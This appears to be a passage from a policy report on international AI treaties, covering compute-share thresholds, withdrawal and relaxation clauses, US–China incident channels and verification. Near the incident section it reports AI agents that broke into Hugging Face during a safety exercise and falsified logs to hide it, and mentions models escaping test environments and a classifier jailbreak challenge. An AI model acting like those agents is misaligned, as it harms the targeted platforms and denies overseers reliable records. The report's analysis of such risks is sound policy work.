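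A government that rejected the prohibitions in Villalobos and Maas's hybrid would have to stay out of the whole system. Under the other proposal, it could join the convention and vote in the conference without accepting the safety protocol. The hybrid would probably have fewer members at first, but other states would know more about what each member had agreed to do.

### The Council of Europe's convention as an existing test

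The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the European Union, has an AI convention with broad principles, a conference of the parties and a preamble that anticipates further instruments. Because the convention deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, it is a poor test of whether states would accept a cap on training, but a better one of whether weak initial duties attract wide participation.

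*Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell 2025), a report led by a researcher at the Global Public Policy Institute (GPPi), describes negotiations dominated by the United States and the European Commission. The United States would accept binding rules for public bodies and their contractors, but not for private companies in general. The Commission wanted companies covered, with a right for states to exempt them. American officials did want national security covered, partly so that countries such as China could not join without accepting limits on their security services. The Commission had no mandate to agree, because EU governments had insisted on excluding national security from the AI Act. The final text lets each party decide how to treat companies and exempts national security.

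Under Article 3 of the convention (Council of Europe, 2024), a party need not apply it to activities that protect its national security interests, though these must still respect international law. The convention excludes national defence entirely. It also excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It therefore does not cover most of the training that a safety treaty would limit.

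Each party must address the risks from private companies, but it may either apply the convention's principles to them or take "other appropriate measures". It must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and can change it at any time. A new government could therefore weaken the rules for companies without leaving the treaty. As of 23 October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed declarations from only three of the 21 signatories. Norway will apply the principles to companies, the EU will do so through its AI Act, and Ukraine chose other measures.

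Companies seem to have expected the convention to cause them little trouble. Hoxtell reports that their attendance at the plenary meetings dropped considerably after negotiators released a consolidated draft in July 2023. The EU also expected the AI Act to satisfy its duties under the convention, which therefore requires little beyond what the EU would have done anyway.

Monitoring depends on the parties' own reports. Each party must report to the conference within two years of joining and periodically after that, and the conference can make recommendations. The convention has no inspections or penalties. GPPi's policy brief *Anchoring Global AI Governance* notes that the convention lacks a clearly defined compliance mechanism, which the conference will have to design.

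The conference cannot start work until the convention enters into force, which requires five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members. On 23 October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database listed only one, by the EU in May. The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so the convention needed four more ratifications, at least three of them by members. The tobacco convention received 40 ratifications in less time than the AI convention took to receive its first. Rotenberg counts 45 participating countries rather than 21, probably because the count includes the EU's member states, on whose behalf the EU signed.

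Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) suggests reasons for the delay. Ratification can require parliamentary votes, legal reviews and new national laws. Governments may also hesitate because the conference, once it existed, would interpret the convention and develop common expectations. The article reports that the lawyer Mujib Jimoh calls the treaty "expressive hard law", meaning that states gain a reputation for supporting binding rules before the treaty's institutions exist.

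Negotiators accepted weaker duties to attract more participants, above all the United States, but GPPi considers American ratification highly unlikely under President Trump. China and India have not signed either. Villalobos and Maas note that other states may join only if all existing parties agree, and that countries left out of the negotiations may choose not to join. Brazil and India both declined to sign the Council of Europe's earlier cybercrime convention, partly because they had been left out of negotiating it, although Brazil joined in 2022. The experience so far suggests that weak duties are not enough to attract the states that matter most.

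### When most states join but most compute stays out

Even a strict protocol can cover too little if its entry into force depends only on how many states join. Suppose 120 of 200 states join a protocol that caps training compute, and together they hold 15% of the world's AI compute. Among the states that stay out, country A holds 55% of the world's AI compute, country B holds 20%, and the rest hold 10%.

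If the protocol needs 100 ratifications, it enters into force. It then binds 60% of states but covers only 15% of compute. Companies in A and B can continue as before, and developers in the 120 states have a reason to move there.

Suppose the protocol also requires its parties to hold two-thirds of world compute, as the Montreal Protocol did for consumption. The 120 states are about 52 percentage points short, so the cap doesn't take effect. If A joins, the total rises to 70% and the protocol takes effect. If every state except A joins, the total is 45%. A can therefore block the protocol on its own, but B can't, because the other states could reach 80% without it.

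In general, if the protocol requires a share *T* of world compute, a state with share *s* can block it whenever

*s* > 1 − *T*.

If a protocol takes effect only once states with two-thirds of the compute have joined, any state with more than a third has a veto. To ensure that a state with 20% of the compute also takes part, negotiators would have to set the threshold above 80%, which would give that state a veto too. They cannot avoid this, because a rule that makes a state's participation necessary also lets that state block the protocol by staying out.

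The veto does limited harm to the other states, because without it A could still stay out, leaving the 120 states with the burden of a cap that did little to reduce the danger. But A can use the veto to demand a higher cap or a special exemption, much as Russia gained leverage when the Kyoto Protocol on climate change could not take effect without its ratification. Negotiators could reduce that leverage by letting lighter duties, such as reporting incidents, begin after 30 ratifications and delaying only the cap until the compute share is met.

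They would also have to agree on how to count compute. If an American company owns a data centre in the United Arab Emirates, the chips there could count for either country, and the choice might decide whether a state has a veto. The Montreal Protocol avoided later disputes by using consumption in a fixed year. Shares of AI compute change faster, so a fixed year might leave a new leader out of the calculation.

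### Whether AI moves too fast for protocols

The most obvious objection to the design is that AI advances faster than states negotiate. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, if negotiators adopted a protocol with a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP to prevent models above a certain level of ability, the cap would be too high by the time it took effect. If the protocol took 1.3 years to enter into force, as the Montreal Protocol did, developers could by then reach the same ability with about 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If it took 5.9 years, as the tobacco protocol did, they would need only about 1.5 × 10²² FLOP.

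Adjustable annexes are a good answer to part of this problem. The parties could put the cap on training compute in an annex and lower it without new ratifications, as the ozone parties did with their CFC limits. If an adjustment took six months, the compute needed for the same ability would fall by a factor of about 1.7 in that time, but negotiators could set the cap lower to allow for this. However, adjustments would only change figures already in the treaty, so the parties would need an amendment if developers began to gain dangerous abilities from something other than training compute. Governments that reject outside authority might also refuse to let other states tighten their limits by vote. Weighting votes by compute would reassure the United States and China, but it would repeat the grievance of states that have little compute.

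Provisional application, in which states agree to apply all or part of a treaty before it enters into force, could shorten the wait for ratification. States applied the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade this way from 1948 until the World Trade Organization replaced it in 1995, so a provisional arrangement can last. It can also have serious legal consequences. Russia signed the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects energy investments, and applied it provisionally but never ratified it. In 2014 arbitrators ordered Russia to pay about $50 billion to former shareholders of the oil company Yukos. Governments that remember that award will read such a clause carefully. Provisional application also bypasses legislatures to some extent, and a state can usually end it by announcing that it won't ratify. It is therefore better suited to starting inspections and reports than to securing a long-term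 limit.

States could also sign the first protocol together with the convention. The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons opened with three protocols, and each state had to accept at least two to join. If an AI convention applied the same rule to Cass-Beggs and colleagues' nine subjects, a government could choose access and benefit sharing and avoid the safety protocol. To prevent this, the convention would have to make the safety protocol compulsory. Governments then could not take credit for joining while putting off the limits, but they would have to settle the hardest questions before anyone could sign. The United States and China would be negotiating much the same agreement as under a separate safety treaty, so the two-step design would save time only on the other subjects.

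## Withdrawal, expiry and relaxation clauses

A government that has accepted a cap on training compute may later want to drop it, because a state outside the agreement is catching up or because an election has brought in people who never wanted a cap. Most treaties allow withdrawal. A right to leave means that a state gives up less sovereignty by joining, since it can regain its freedom to decide, but it also makes the cap less durable because the next government inherits that right.

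Helfer's *Flexibility in International Agreements* compares exit clauses to insurance policies. States are more likely to ratify a treaty they can leave if it turns out badly, and they may accept stricter duties under it. Without a lawful way out, a state that finds compliance unexpectedly burdensome is more likely to break the rules. This matters a good deal for AI, because a state has to announce its withdrawal but would probably cheat in secret. But if leaving is too easy, states will leave whenever compliance becomes inconvenient, and partners who expect this have less reason to invest in complying.

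*International Agreements, Economic Sovereignty and Exit* uses a mathematical model to reach a less optimistic result. If governments are unsure about future policy at home, the possibility that one of them will leave makes it best for them to cooperate less from the start. The two views are compatible, since a government can abandon a treaty whether or not it has an exit clause.

### Four ways to end or loosen a limit

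| Mechanism | What it does | If no government acts |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal | Ends one state's membership, usually after a notice period | The limit continues |
| Expiry | Ends the agreement on a fixed date | The limit ends |
| Suspension | Stops some or all duties for a time, while the state remains a party | The limit continues |
| Relaxation condition | Raises the limit once an agreed event or decision occurs | The limit continues until then |

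Withdrawal from a two-party treaty ends it for both, while a treaty with many parties normally continues without the state that left, as Helfer explains in *Terminating Treaties* (2012). If a treaty has no exit clause, the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties presumes that states cannot leave on their own, unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. Even then, a state must give 12 months' notice. Humphrey Waldock, one of the convention's drafters, wanted it to list subjects, including disarmament, on which treaties without an exit clause would last indefinitely, but his colleagues could not agree on the list. An AI treaty would therefore be harder to leave lawfully if it had no exit clause, but a determined government could still leave and argue about the law afterwards.

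### Notice periods and waiting periods

*Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau, 2010) studied a random sample of 142 treaties. Helfer reports that 60% had an exit clause. Almost all the human rights agreements had one, but more than half of the security agreements did not. Notice periods were most often 12 or six months, and most clauses let a state leave without giving a reason. *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses* (Koremenos, 2016) found withdrawal provisions in 70% of another sample. Only about 6% of the agreements in that sample had no withdrawal provision, no end date and no escape clause, which lets a state temporarily set aside a duty.

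A notice period is the time between a state's announcement that it will leave a treaty and its departure. A waiting period starts when the treaty enters into force, and no state may give notice until it ends. Helfer (2019), in *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit*, reports Koremenos's finding that states tend to choose longer notice periods where each party could gain by cheating on the others, and longer waiting periods where governments doubt that they or their successors will stay committed. Both conditions apply to a compute cap, since each state could gain by exceeding it while the others comply, and a later government might not stay committed to it.

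A waiting period protects a new agreement from withdrawal by the next government, but not by later ones. The Paris Agreement on climate change barred countries from giving notice of withdrawal for the first three years, and then required a year's notice. President Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave, but it could not do so until 4 November 2020, the day after he lost the election. President Biden rejoined, and the country was outside the agreement for only 107 days. When Trump gave notice again in January 2025, the waiting period had passed, so the United States was out a year later.

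A state can also make exit harder under its own law, without giving outsiders any authority. Estonia's constitution requires parliament to approve withdrawal from many kinds of treaty. In 2017 a South African court ruled that the government could not leave the International Criminal Court without parliament's approval, and the government revoked its notice of withdrawal. The US Congress passed a similar rule for NATO in 2023. A comparable US law on an AI treaty would reassure China to some extent, though a later Congress could repeal it.

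### Exit in arms control

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 restricted American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles. It had no end date, but either side could leave on six months' notice if it decided that "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests. President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001. He argued that the treaty kept the United States from defending itself against terrorists and "rogue-state" missiles. He did not accuse Russia of cheating, so better Russian compliance could not have saved the treaty. An AI cap could likewise fail even if every member complied, because a member might withdraw when a state outside the cap began to catch up.

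The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. The United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing a forbidden missile, gave six months' notice in February 2019 and left in August. Sixteen days later it tested a missile that the treaty would have banned. American officials had announced research on such missiles in 2017, which they said the treaty allowed as long as there were no flight tests. A state can thus obey a treaty and still be ready to do what it bans almost as soon as the notice period ends.

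North Korea's exit from the Non-Proliferation Treaty shows that the legality of a withdrawal may matter little in practice. The treaty requires three months' notice. North Korea gave notice in March 1993 and suspended it one day before it took effect. In January 2003 it declared that it was leaving at once, arguing that only one day of notice remained. The United States and many others do not accept that it left lawfully, but North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. It had built the plant that extracted its plutonium while it was still a party.

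New START, the 2010 treaty that capped deployed American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired after Russia had suspended its participation in February 2023, claiming that Western support for Ukraine made inspections impossible. Russia promised to respect the caps and did not formally withdraw, and the United States also kept to them, according to Breaking Defense (2026). The treaty's chief American negotiator, Rose Gottemoeller, argues in The Pulse of NH's *US-Russia nuclear arms treaty expires as Trump looks to include China* that the binding caps themselves held back a Russian build-up. She adds that American intelligence could detect violations without Russian help. But this detection was imprecise. In early 2025 the State Department reported that Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for part of 2024, though it saw no large breach.

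New START allowed only one extension, which the parties had used in 2021, so it was due to end on 5 February 2026. In September 2025 President Putin offered to keep the main caps for another year, without verification, as the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* notes. Trump called this a good idea, but his government never formally replied, according to Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*. After the treaty expired, he called it "badly negotiated" (DW (2026)) and asked for a new one. His officials wanted limits on all Russian nuclear weapons and on China's growing arsenal, but China refused to take part in talks at that stage. On 11 February Russia's foreign minister said Russia would observe the old caps only as long as the United States did. Letting New START expire required no formal act from Trump, whereas withdrawing would have required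 him to give notice and cite extraordinary events.

### Finke's conditions for raising a cap

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Lennart Finke considers how states should loosen a cap on training compute. He assumes that China and the members of NATO have signed, that some less capable states have not, and that no party can remotely switch off another's chips. None of the earlier treaties he surveys specifies when its purpose has been achieved and its limits should end. This question is pressing for AI because the parties would give up large economic benefits while the cap remained in place.

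He judges possible conditions by four criteria. In order of importance, these are:

1. accuracy, or whether the condition shows that the risks have really been dealt with
2. preservation of sovereignty
3. verifiability, or whether all parties can tell that the condition has been met
4. precedent in earlier treaties.

The order depends on what governments believe. Finke would give sovereignty, verifiability and precedent less weight if governments were more worried about catastrophe. His ratings of seven options follow.

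| Condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No relaxation condition | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A global AI development project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
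| Conditions specified later | Not rated | High | Not rated | Medium |

A fixed expiry date is easy to check but does not depend on how dangerous larger models are, and developers who expect the cap to end can spend the last months preparing for a much larger training run. The cap could instead end after a period without incidents, but such a period is weak evidence that larger models would be safe, and someone who wanted to keep the cap could cause an incident on purpose.

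Only progress in preparedness, meaning safety research and society's ability to withstand harm from AI, scores high on accuracy. But it is hard to define how much progress is enough. Finke cites *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), in which testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system answer ten harmful requests, and none got it to answer all ten. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. Governments that had relied on the earlier result would have raised the cap too soon.

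Finke therefore recommends fixing the cap for five years and creating a new organisation at the start to work out the conditions for raising it. The conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on the conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. Until then, a state could withdraw on four months' notice because of extraordinary events. He would leave out this right if no state outside the agreement could develop frontier AI.

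### Four months' notice and secret preparation

Finke bases the four-month notice period on data-centre construction times. He imagines a state outside the agreement that has acquired enough chips to train at the cap and started building a data centre for them. A party that wants to stay ahead must be free to exceed the cap by the time the building is finished. The fastest plan for a one-gigawatt data centre takes 12 months, but the fastest completed frontier facility took about four, so he chooses four. About 28% of the 86 agreements that Koremenos and Nau analysed had notice periods of four months or less.

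Let *T* be the outsider's construction time and *d* the time the parties take to notice the work. The notice period *N* must then satisfy

*N* ≤ *T* − *d*.

Finke's figure assumes that *T* is four months and *d* is zero. If detection takes a month, the parties can allow at most three months' notice. If builders also cut construction to two months, the parties can allow at most one month's notice.

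The parties need longer notice to protect themselves from each other. Suppose one of them secretly builds a data centre and prepares its data and software before it gives notice, so that it can start a forbidden run on the day it leaves. If the others need *P* months to get ready, its lead is *P* − *N*. With four months' notice and 12 months of preparation, the lead is eight months. That is slightly more than the seven months by which, on the estimate Finke uses, American models lead Chinese ones. To remove the lead, *N* must be at least *P*, so a notice period that deals with both dangers has to satisfy

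*P* ≤ *N* ≤ *T* − *d*.

If the parties build as fast as the outsider, *P* equals *T*, and no notice period works unless they detect the outsider's construction immediately. Faster construction would help the parties catch up with a state that had left, but would also give them less time to respond to an outsider.

Finke's cap lets states keep running the models they already have, and they could switch the data centre chips that do this to training. The other parties might then need only weeks to respond to a withdrawal, in which case four months' notice would be plenty. But an outsider with similar data centres could also start training at once, before any party's notice period ended.

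Secret preparation has happened before. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 capped battleships at 35,000 tons and required two years' notice of withdrawal. When Japan gave notice in December 1934, its navy was already designing ships of more than 60,000 tons, and Japan began building the first of them within a year of the treaty's end. Finke cites the treaty's relative success to argue for omitting a withdrawal clause where possible. The treaty is an odd example, since it let any party leave after its first 14 years and Japan did so at the first opportunity.

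The Second London Naval Treaty of 1936 let its parties exceed its limits if a state outside the treaty did. In 1938 Britain, France and the United States raised the battleship limit to 45,000 tons after Japan, which was outside the treaty, refused to say what it was building. An AI agreement could similarly let its parties raise its limits together at short notice in response to an outsider, but require a year's notice from a party that wanted to leave for its own reasons. The agreement and its inspections would then survive an outsider's advance, provided that the parties agreed on what the outsider was doing.

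### Who decides when the limit ends

Someone has to judge whether preparedness has improved enough. Suppose the parties appoint a council of experts and keep the cap until the council approves an increase. The council might estimate the chance of human extinction over the next 25 years with and without the cap. Finke objects that a government may weigh the risks differently, such as by worrying more about unemployment than rogue AI, and that the parties together may be bolder or more cautious than the experts. The objection is sound, because a state that had to obey the council would have handed over a decision about its own economy and security. It is weaker if the council may answer only narrow technical questions that the parties have chosen in advance. But developers would then work to pass those tests, whether or not this made their models safer.

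Under Finke's recommendation, the new organisation proposes conditions and the parties decide whether to accept them. This keeps authority with states, but the outcome depends heavily on what happens when they disagree. Suppose that after five years China accepts the proposed conditions, while a new American president rejects them and refuses an extension. The cap then ends, even if the experts and every other party consider that dangerous. If the cap instead continued until all the parties agreed to raise it, any one of them could hold the others to it indefinitely, and the United States would be unlikely to sign. Finke mentions that a chosen subset of the parties could decide, but the United States and China would each insist on being included.

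States would give up little more sovereignty if the cap were extended automatically for two years unless a party formally withdrew. A government that wanted the cap to end could still leave, but it would have to give notice and defend its reasons, as Bush did in 2001.

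## Dialogues and incident notification

The United States and China have not agreed to any caps on AI, but in 2026 they agreed to talk about its risks and to warn each other of serious incidents. Such promises are confidence-building measures, which are exchanges of information or warnings that lower the risk of misunderstanding without limiting anyone's conduct. No other kind of agreement requires a state to give up so little sovereignty. The state can still train any AI system it likes, and it doesn't have to admit inspectors or give power to a third party. It gives up some secrecy, but usually decides how much.

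### How the Cold War measures worked

During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, one of Nikita Khrushchev's letters took about half a day to reach President Kennedy. In June 1963 the American and Soviet governments agreed to set up a direct hotline. It carried typed messages instead of speech, so each side could translate exactly and think before replying. They first used it in a crisis during the Six-Day War of 1967. After Israel attacked the American ship *Liberty*, President Johnson told Moscow over the hotline that American aircraft were flying to the ship's aid. Soviet commanders might otherwise have taken the flights for intervention. However, the hotline didn't ensure that messages were truthful. President Carter used it in December 1979 to protest against the invasion of Afghanistan, and said publicly that Leonid Brezhnev's reply misstated the facts.

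The closest precedent for an AI incident channel is a 1971 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised to tell each other immediately about any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk a war. They also promised advance notice of some missile launches. In 1988 they extended this to every launch of a long-range missile from land or submarine, with at least 24 hours' notice of the date, launch area and impact area. When Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, it said it would keep sending these notices, which suggests that undemanding measures can outlast limits on weapons.

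A warning also has to reach the people who need it. In January 1995 Russian radar crews detected a rocket off Norway and took it for a possible American missile, and President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated. The rocket carried instruments for studying the northern lights. Norway had notified Russia weeks earlier, but nobody had told the crews.

The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 went a little beyond a confidence-building measure because it restricted how American and Soviet crews behaved, though it left both navies free to build whatever ships they wanted. Before the agreement, their ships had been colliding and their aircraft had been making mock attack runs. The two navies agreed not to simulate attacks on each other's ships, to keep surveillance vessels at a safe distance, and to announce exercises that endangered shipping. Their officers met every year to review incidents.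 American naval officials reported far fewer dangerous encounters afterwards, though better relations in the 1970s probably explain some of the decline. The agreement did not stop Soviet ships from deliberately bumping two American warships in the Black Sea in 1988.

The evidence for all these measures is thin, because nobody can count the wars they may have prevented. The American experience with Chinese channels is also discouraging. After a Chinese fighter and an American surveillance aircraft collided in 2001, the American ambassador could not reach senior officials for hours. In August 2022 China suspended several military dialogues in protest at a visit to Taiwan by the speaker of the US House of Representatives. In February 2023 its defence minister declined a call after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. China has tended to treat communication as something a rival earns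 by good behaviour, so a channel may close when it is needed.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The current U.S.-China dialogue on AI is the second attempt. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in San Francisco in November 2023 to start government talks on AI, and officials held the first round in May 2024, according to Fudan University. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* recounts that both sides described that round warmly. Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue* reported that they later agreed to a second round, but it did not happen before Biden left office. The main result of those years was the 2024 understanding on human control of nuclear weapons, which both governments recorded in their summaries of the leaders' meeting in Lima that November.

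After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, Bessent said the two countries would "set up a protocol" to keep AI models away from non-state actors, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026). In Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said the leaders had agreed to a dialogue between their governments but did not mention a protocol.

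The new dialogue has had at least one round. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported on 21 September that Chinese and US teams had discussed AI during trade consultations. Taiwan's United Daily News, in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, calls this the first round and says that Bessent and China's vice premier He Lifeng led it.

Xi's state visit to Washington a few days later produced the firmest texts so far. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which match closely. Both announce a dialogue on risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The American text uses "SI" where the Chinese uses "AI", and schedules the next exchange "by November" rather than "in November". The Greek site InfoCom noted in *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) that neither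 government specified which incidents would justify using the channel, what information it would carry or when it would open. The two governments planned a separate memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи по вопросам искусственного интеллекта* (2026), from the Azerbaijani agency Report, cites the official text of the speech, in which he said that each country would use the channel to notify the other of serious incidents involving its own models. That wording does not make clear who should give the warning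 when criminals in a third country misuse a Chinese model that anyone can download.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Xinhua's report that Xi called for joint work to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. The White House had not published its own account when CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* appeared soon after the meeting. Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed to create some common safety mechanisms, according to TVN24's *Trump i Xi porozumieli się w sprawie AI*, but the report gives no details.

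Bessent made the other oral claim, that humans must take part in military decisions. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying both that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes" and that "no major military operation" should start without one. The first version would forbid a drone to choose its own target, while the second would allow it once a person had ordered the operation. China has not clearly promised either, because there is no written text.

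United Daily News reported that the two governments had set the next formal round for 27 November.

### What counts as an incident

No published text defines an incident, so it is unclear which events the US and China would report to each other. Experts and people close to the talks suggest quite different triggers. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo says one likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, 玉渊谭天, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, cites a person involved on the Chinese side of the talks and stresses models that escape or go out of control.

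| Event | Unauthorised access | Serious harm | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| An American agent enters a Chinese website unprompted and damages nothing | Report | Probably no report | Report |
| An agent accidentally shuts down a hospital abroad | Report | Report | Report |
| A model escapes its test environment but stays on its developer's network | No report | No report | Report |
| A thief copies a model's parameters | Probably no report | No report yet | No report |

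The third event might be the most informative for safety, because it would warn other developers of a failure before anyone was hurt. It is also the one a government has least reason to disclose. Let *q* be the chance that the other side notices an incident and mistakes it for an attack, *H* the harm that such a mistake would do, and *C* the cost of disclosure in secrets and reputation. A government that considers only its own interest gives a warning if

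*q* × *H* > *C*.

For a failure inside a company's own network, *q* is close to zero, so the government probably won't report it. Governments are therefore likely to use the channel for incidents that look like attacks and leave most others unreported, unless the parties agree on a duty to report them.

Even a government willing to explain an incident may not learn the cause in time. In July 2026, during a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to hide what they had done by falsifying logs. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI says it did not work out until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. If the target had been a Chinese platform, Beijing would have faced a large, concealed attack from American systems for three days. Washington could not have explained the attack until a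 week after it ended, because OpenAI did not know its agents were involved. Beijing could still have used a channel to ask Washington about the attack, and the answer would have been more useful if Washington could have ordered American companies to check their systems that day.

Triolo argues that each government first needs domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents. California's law requires developers to report critical incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The 24-hour deadline might suit an international channel, but 15 days would be too slow to help in a crisis.

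Each government also needs someone to answer the other's messages. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asks "who sits at each end", and the two governments have no obvious pair of agencies for the role. The American office that tests frontier models belongs to the Commerce Department and relies largely on agreements with companies. Its closest Chinese counterpart is a network of research institutions, while other authorities regulate AI services. Bessent and He, who currently lead the dialogue, are economic officials, and both sides prepare it within their trade talks. This gives the dialogue senior attention, but a dispute over tariffs or chips could interrupt it. Triolo suggests a dedicated technical staff. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy argue in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the two governments need a habit of talking, which the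 American and Soviet navies developed through yearly meetings.

### What rivals could safely discuss

Many specialists want experts to exchange views before governments negotiate rules. Chan considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", and several Chinese scholars also want to start small. The aisafetychina newsletter reports that one researcher at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) calls a sweeping framework unrealistic. She proposes exchanges on safety testing, an agreed vocabulary, and joint exercises simulating an AI incident. Her colleague Sun Chenghao would extend the 2024 statement on nuclear decisions to other nuclear powers. 玉渊谭天 also argues for settling basic terms first, because two governments can't coordinate a response to a major risk if they disagree about what counts as one.

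The usual objection to cooperation is that safety research also helps a rival. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) address this in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* They sort research areas by whether cooperation could advance dangerous capabilities, reveal sensitive information or give the other side an opening to do harm. They conclude that two areas, verification methods and shared protocols, may be suitable.

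The two sides could agree on a form for reporting incidents that gives the time, the systems affected and whether the developer has regained control, without either learning how the other trains its models. Tests for dangerous abilities are harder to share. A rival may learn something about bioweapons from the questions in a test, and can learn from the scores how capable a model is. Bessent's planned exchange on testing could avoid most of these risks if it covered how to design and run a test but left out the questions and results. Some work is risky however carefully the parties share it. For example, a method that makes an AI agent follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful to an army.

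Another advantage of verification research is that the two governments can do it together before either accepts a limit. If they later wanted one, they would already have some of the tools, though doubts would remain about whether China's compliance could be checked without exposing secrets.

### Whether channels lead to limits

Supporters of dialogue often present it as a first step, but the Cold War dates are weak evidence for this. The hotline agreement came in June 1963, two months before the treaty banning nuclear tests everywhere except underground. However, the shock of the Cuban missile crisis probably produced both agreements, and talks on a test ban had begun in 1958.

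A better case is the 1986 Stockholm agreement, under which 35 states had to give 42 days' notice of large military exercises in Europe and allow other members to inspect suspicious activity, with no right to refuse. The Soviet Union had resisted such inspections for decades. A year later it accepted far more intrusive ones in the INF Treaty, and limits on tanks and artillery in Europe followed in 1990. The Stockholm agreement gave armies practice in admitting foreign inspectors, although Mikhail Gorbachev's change of policy did more to make the later agreements possible.

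In 1996 China also signed an agreement with Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan to exchange information about military forces near their borders and restrict exercises there. In 1997 the five states agreed to cap those forces. China and Russia had been settling their border dispute for years and both wanted fewer troops along the border, so the exchanges helped them do what they already intended.

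India and Pakistan have exchanged lists of nuclear sites every January since 1992, and agreed in 2005 to notify each other of ballistic missile tests. The exchanges have continued through several crises, but neither country has accepted a limit on its arsenal, and both arsenals have grown. The American and Chinese armed forces have had a forum on safety at sea since 1998 and rules for encounters since 2014, also without any agreed limit on their forces.

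These cases suggest that warnings and exchanges help governments that already want a limit to reach one, but do little to persuade those that don't. The United States and China look more like India and Pakistan. The day after the September summit, Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News reported, and that he would rather not share its technology. A government might also cite the hotline as proof that it has dealt with AI, and so avoid pressure for anything stricter. That would be a loss if a stricter agreement were within reach, but Chris McGuire, a former White House official, told a panel that the September results may already be close to the most the relationship can bear. If he is right, the hotline is doing little to prevent a stricter agreement.

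The next texts should help show whether the two governments are moving towards limits. A published definition of an incident, with a deadline for reporting it, would be a modest advance. 玉渊谭天 goes further and wants agreed consequences for a side that fails to report, which would give the two governments their first shared rule that either could break. Reporting failures that the other side could not have discovered would be stronger evidence of intent, because it embarrasses the sender and brings little benefit.

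The clearest sign of progress would be an agreement to place a duty on developers. Abiri argues in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that China and the United States should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. If both governments promised to require particular tests, each could then ask whether the other was enforcing them. Meetings that agreed only on the date of the next one would suggest a lack of progress, and the 2024 dialogue ended without agreeing on such a date.

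## Inspection by the other party or by an international agency

A government can check for itself whether a rival is keeping its promises on AI, or it can rely on an international agency. Under the first arrangement, called reciprocal verification, the parties check each other using their own inspectors, data exchanges and intelligence. Under the second, the agency is an inspectorate, whose own staff check compliance on behalf of all parties. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, classes both as direct verification because the inspectors look at the activity itself. Jurisdictional certification is indirect, because outsiders look mainly at the work of a national regulator. States tend to want direct checks on others and indirect checks on themselves, since their own regulator can keep their most valuable secrets from foreigners.

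Brazil and Argentina have combined the two forms of direct verification in a joint nuclear agency, ABACC.

| Question | Reciprocal verification | Inspectorate | Mixed form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main examples | US–Russian missile treaties | Nuclear and chemical-weapons agencies | ABACC |
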